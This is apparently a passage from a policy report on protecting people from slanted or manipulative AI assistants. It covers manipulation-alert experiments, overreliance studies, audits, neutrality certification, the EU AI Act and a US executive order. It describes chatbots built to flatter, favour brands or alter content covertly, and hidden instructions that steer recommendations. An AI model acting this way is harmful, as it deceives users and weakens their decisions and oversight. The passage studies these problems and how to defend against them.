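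The tags were accurate because the researchers had made the chatbot record its tactic before writing each reply, and a real controller would not supply such a record. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. It is also unclear how much the tags and explanations added, because no group saw the notice alone. Every chatbot in the study was manipulative, so the results cannot show whether people would reject an honest one after a false alarm.

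Poonsiriwong and colleagues' tool works from the text alone. It checks a conversation for five patterns, including flattery, favouring a brand and altering content without saying so. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them. People without the tool followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations, while those who received an alert at the time followed 53.7%. A third group, who had to write a response to each alert, followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help.

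Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and the alerts did not noticeably change how aware of manipulation people said they were. The alerts may therefore have helped people resist a slant they could not identify themselves. But each group had only about 30 people, and the sessions were short. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people grow used to repeated warnings, a particular problem for a referee who would see them in case after case.

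### Catching errors and losing good advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured what people lose when a safeguard makes them more cautious. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

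One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model had been less certain about. The last group saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it.

The first two columns of figures below cover logic questions where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The last two show the results of applying those rates to assistants of different quality, where a decision counts as right if the participant took good advice or rejected bad advice.

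| Form of advice | Good advice taken | Bad advice rejected | Right decisions if 50% of advice is good | Right decisions if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting slightly improves decisions when the assistant is poor, but worsens them when it is good. At these rates, it improves decisions only if less than 56% of the contradicting advice is good. Leaving the answer unstated improves them only if less than 70% of that advice is good.

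These thresholds apply only to disagreements, where even an excellent assistant is right less often than usual. In the earlier example, the operator is right 80% of the time and the assistant 90%, but the assistant is right in only 69% of their disagreements. For this pair, highlighting would make decisions worse, and leaving the answer unstated would make almost no difference.

The reminder to verify, a single fixed sentence, was the only change that improved both figures. It was also the only one that significantly increased how much more often people took good advice than bad. But that improvement only just reached significance, and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The improvement also did not appear in the jar task. None of the three changes significantly affected final accuracy on the logic questions.

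The experiment also treats each piece of advice as something to accept or reject whole, but a language model's output can be partly correct, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. A referee's draft might contain ten sound findings and one invented one, and general caution doesn't help the referee decide which to check.

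### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they think before they accept advice, for example by making them answer before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation followed 64% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 48% with cognitive forcing.

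When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those without it and 49% for people who had no AI. Over all the questions, the two groups with AI scored almost the same (57% with forcing and 56% without). Forcing must therefore have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, apparently because people rejected some good advice. A rough calculation from these figures puts accuracy on the questions the AI got right at 67% with forcing and 72% without.

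Later tests have not been very encouraging. In Bo and colleagues' study, all participants answered before seeing any advice, but those who received ordinary advice still adopted 56% of the bad answers that contradicted their own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no benefit from making people write a response. They also cite a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing functions that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

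Designers can instead have the assistant provide information without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. Flags may protect people partly by influencing them less, which would also make a good assistant less helpful.

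Making advice easier to check should help people catch errors without that loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If every sentence in a referee's summary linked to a page in the file, the referee could check a doubtful sentence in seconds. A list of every document in the file, with the unused ones marked, could also reveal documents that the summary leaves out, which links cannot do.

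### Auditing and disclosure

The safeguards so far rely on the operator to notice or resist a slant, while an audit looks for it in the assistant itself. Velez and colleagues suggest asking a public chatbot the same questions over time, which is practical. Suppose a chatbot recommends one brand in 20% of its answers, and its maker secretly raises this to 30%. An auditor who collected about 290 answers before the change and 290 after would have an 80% chance of detecting it. But a difference would not prove steering, because ordinary updates also change a model's answers. Repeated questions would also miss a slant that was there from the start or that appears only for certain users.

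An office assistant needs a different test. An auditor in Nevada could submit the same case file twice, changing only the employer's name, and see whether the recommendation changed. Over many files, this would reveal an instruction to favour a particular company, but not one hidden in a document the employer filed, because the hidden text would be in both versions.

Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. Controllers can publish some of this, as xAI did when it began publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" episode. Outsiders can examine a published prompt, but they have to trust that it is the one in use, and the prompt does not show what the model learned in training or what other people planted in its search results.

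Telling operators who is paying does not necessarily help them much. In Salvi and colleagues' study, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people choosing a sponsored book. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, people who had seen the labels gave up their books at about the same rate as those who had not. Many had apparently not taken in the labels, or had not connected them with the chatbot's enthusiastic recommendations. They also had little reason to resist, since a sponsored book may be good. A warning helped Orchinik and Rand's participants more, perhaps because they already had opinions to defend.

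AI companies also test their own models for political bias. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposing political positions, and checked whether models answered both with equal care. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The test can catch a model that writes a good essay for one party and a weak one for the other, but it measures balance, which is the wrong standard when the evidence favours one side. It also tests the model as its maker supplies it, before a deployer such as Truth Social chooses the sources or adds instructions.

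### Certifying neutrality

A regulator or auditor might certify assistants that pass such tests, but a certificate could lead people to trust an assistant more than they should. Suppose 90 of every 100 assistants are neutral, and an audit passes all 90 but catches only five of the ten slanted ones. About 95% of the certified assistants (90 of 95) are then neutral. In the probability model used earlier, a "yes" from a certified assistant should raise an undecided operator's belief to 86%, compared with 83% without the certificate. An operator who treats the certificate as proof of neutrality will raise their belief to 90%.

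The certificate does no such harm to operators who already assume an assistant is neutral. They would be 90% sure with or without it, and removing half of the slanted assistants makes that confidence a little less mistaken. The danger is to cautious operators, who might stop checking.

Operators may also assume that a certificate covers more than the auditors tested. An assistant can treat Republicans and Democrats alike and still favour employers over workers, and its controller can change its instructions the day after the audit. Jones and colleagues found that people who had confirmed an assistant's good record were easier to mislead afterwards. A certificate might have a similar effect on operators who have checked nothing themselves. Researchers could test this by giving people the same slanted assistant with and without a certificate. A more cautious certificate would state what the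 auditors tested, when, and how large a slant they could have missed.

### European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias". The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum claims, as well as tools that help courts research facts and law.

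These duties do not yet apply. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most people who ask a general assistant about products or politics. The Act also exempts some systems on the list if they only do preparatory work and do not materially influence the decision. The maker of a summarising tool might claim this exemption, although a summary can shape a decision by what it leaves out. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

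Requiring people to be aware of automation bias also seems a weak protection, judging by Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where a warning helped little while the AI was on. They object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the competence overseers need. A stricter rule could require organisations to plant known errors in an assistant's output and measure how many their staff catch.

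Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in any AI system, high-risk or not. A technique is banned only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can cover harm to someone other than the person deceived, so a family's loss could count if a slanted assistant tricked an official into denying them benefits. Steering a reader towards a sponsored book almost certainly would not count. A small shift in many people's political views is harder to classify, because it is nearly impossible to prove that any one person would have decided otherwise. The ban also does not cover an assistant that misleads by mistake, without using a manipulative or deceptive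 technique.

### American federal rules

The main US federal rule on AI neutrality, the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to government purchasing. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

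In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Sellers must provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests.

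The second principle is partly a rule against hidden steering, because it exempts judgments that the user can see. A developer may sell a politically slanted model if users can see the slant. But the order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma, so a government with its own political interests helps decide what counts as neutral. Officials who share the government's views might see a model that passed as impartial even if their colleagues see it as slanted.

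The order works through contracts with sellers, so it does little to restrain an agency that adds its own slanted instructions. It also doesn't cover commercial slants, private companies, or members of the public who use the same models. It doesn't protect Nevada's referees either, because state governments buy their own systems.
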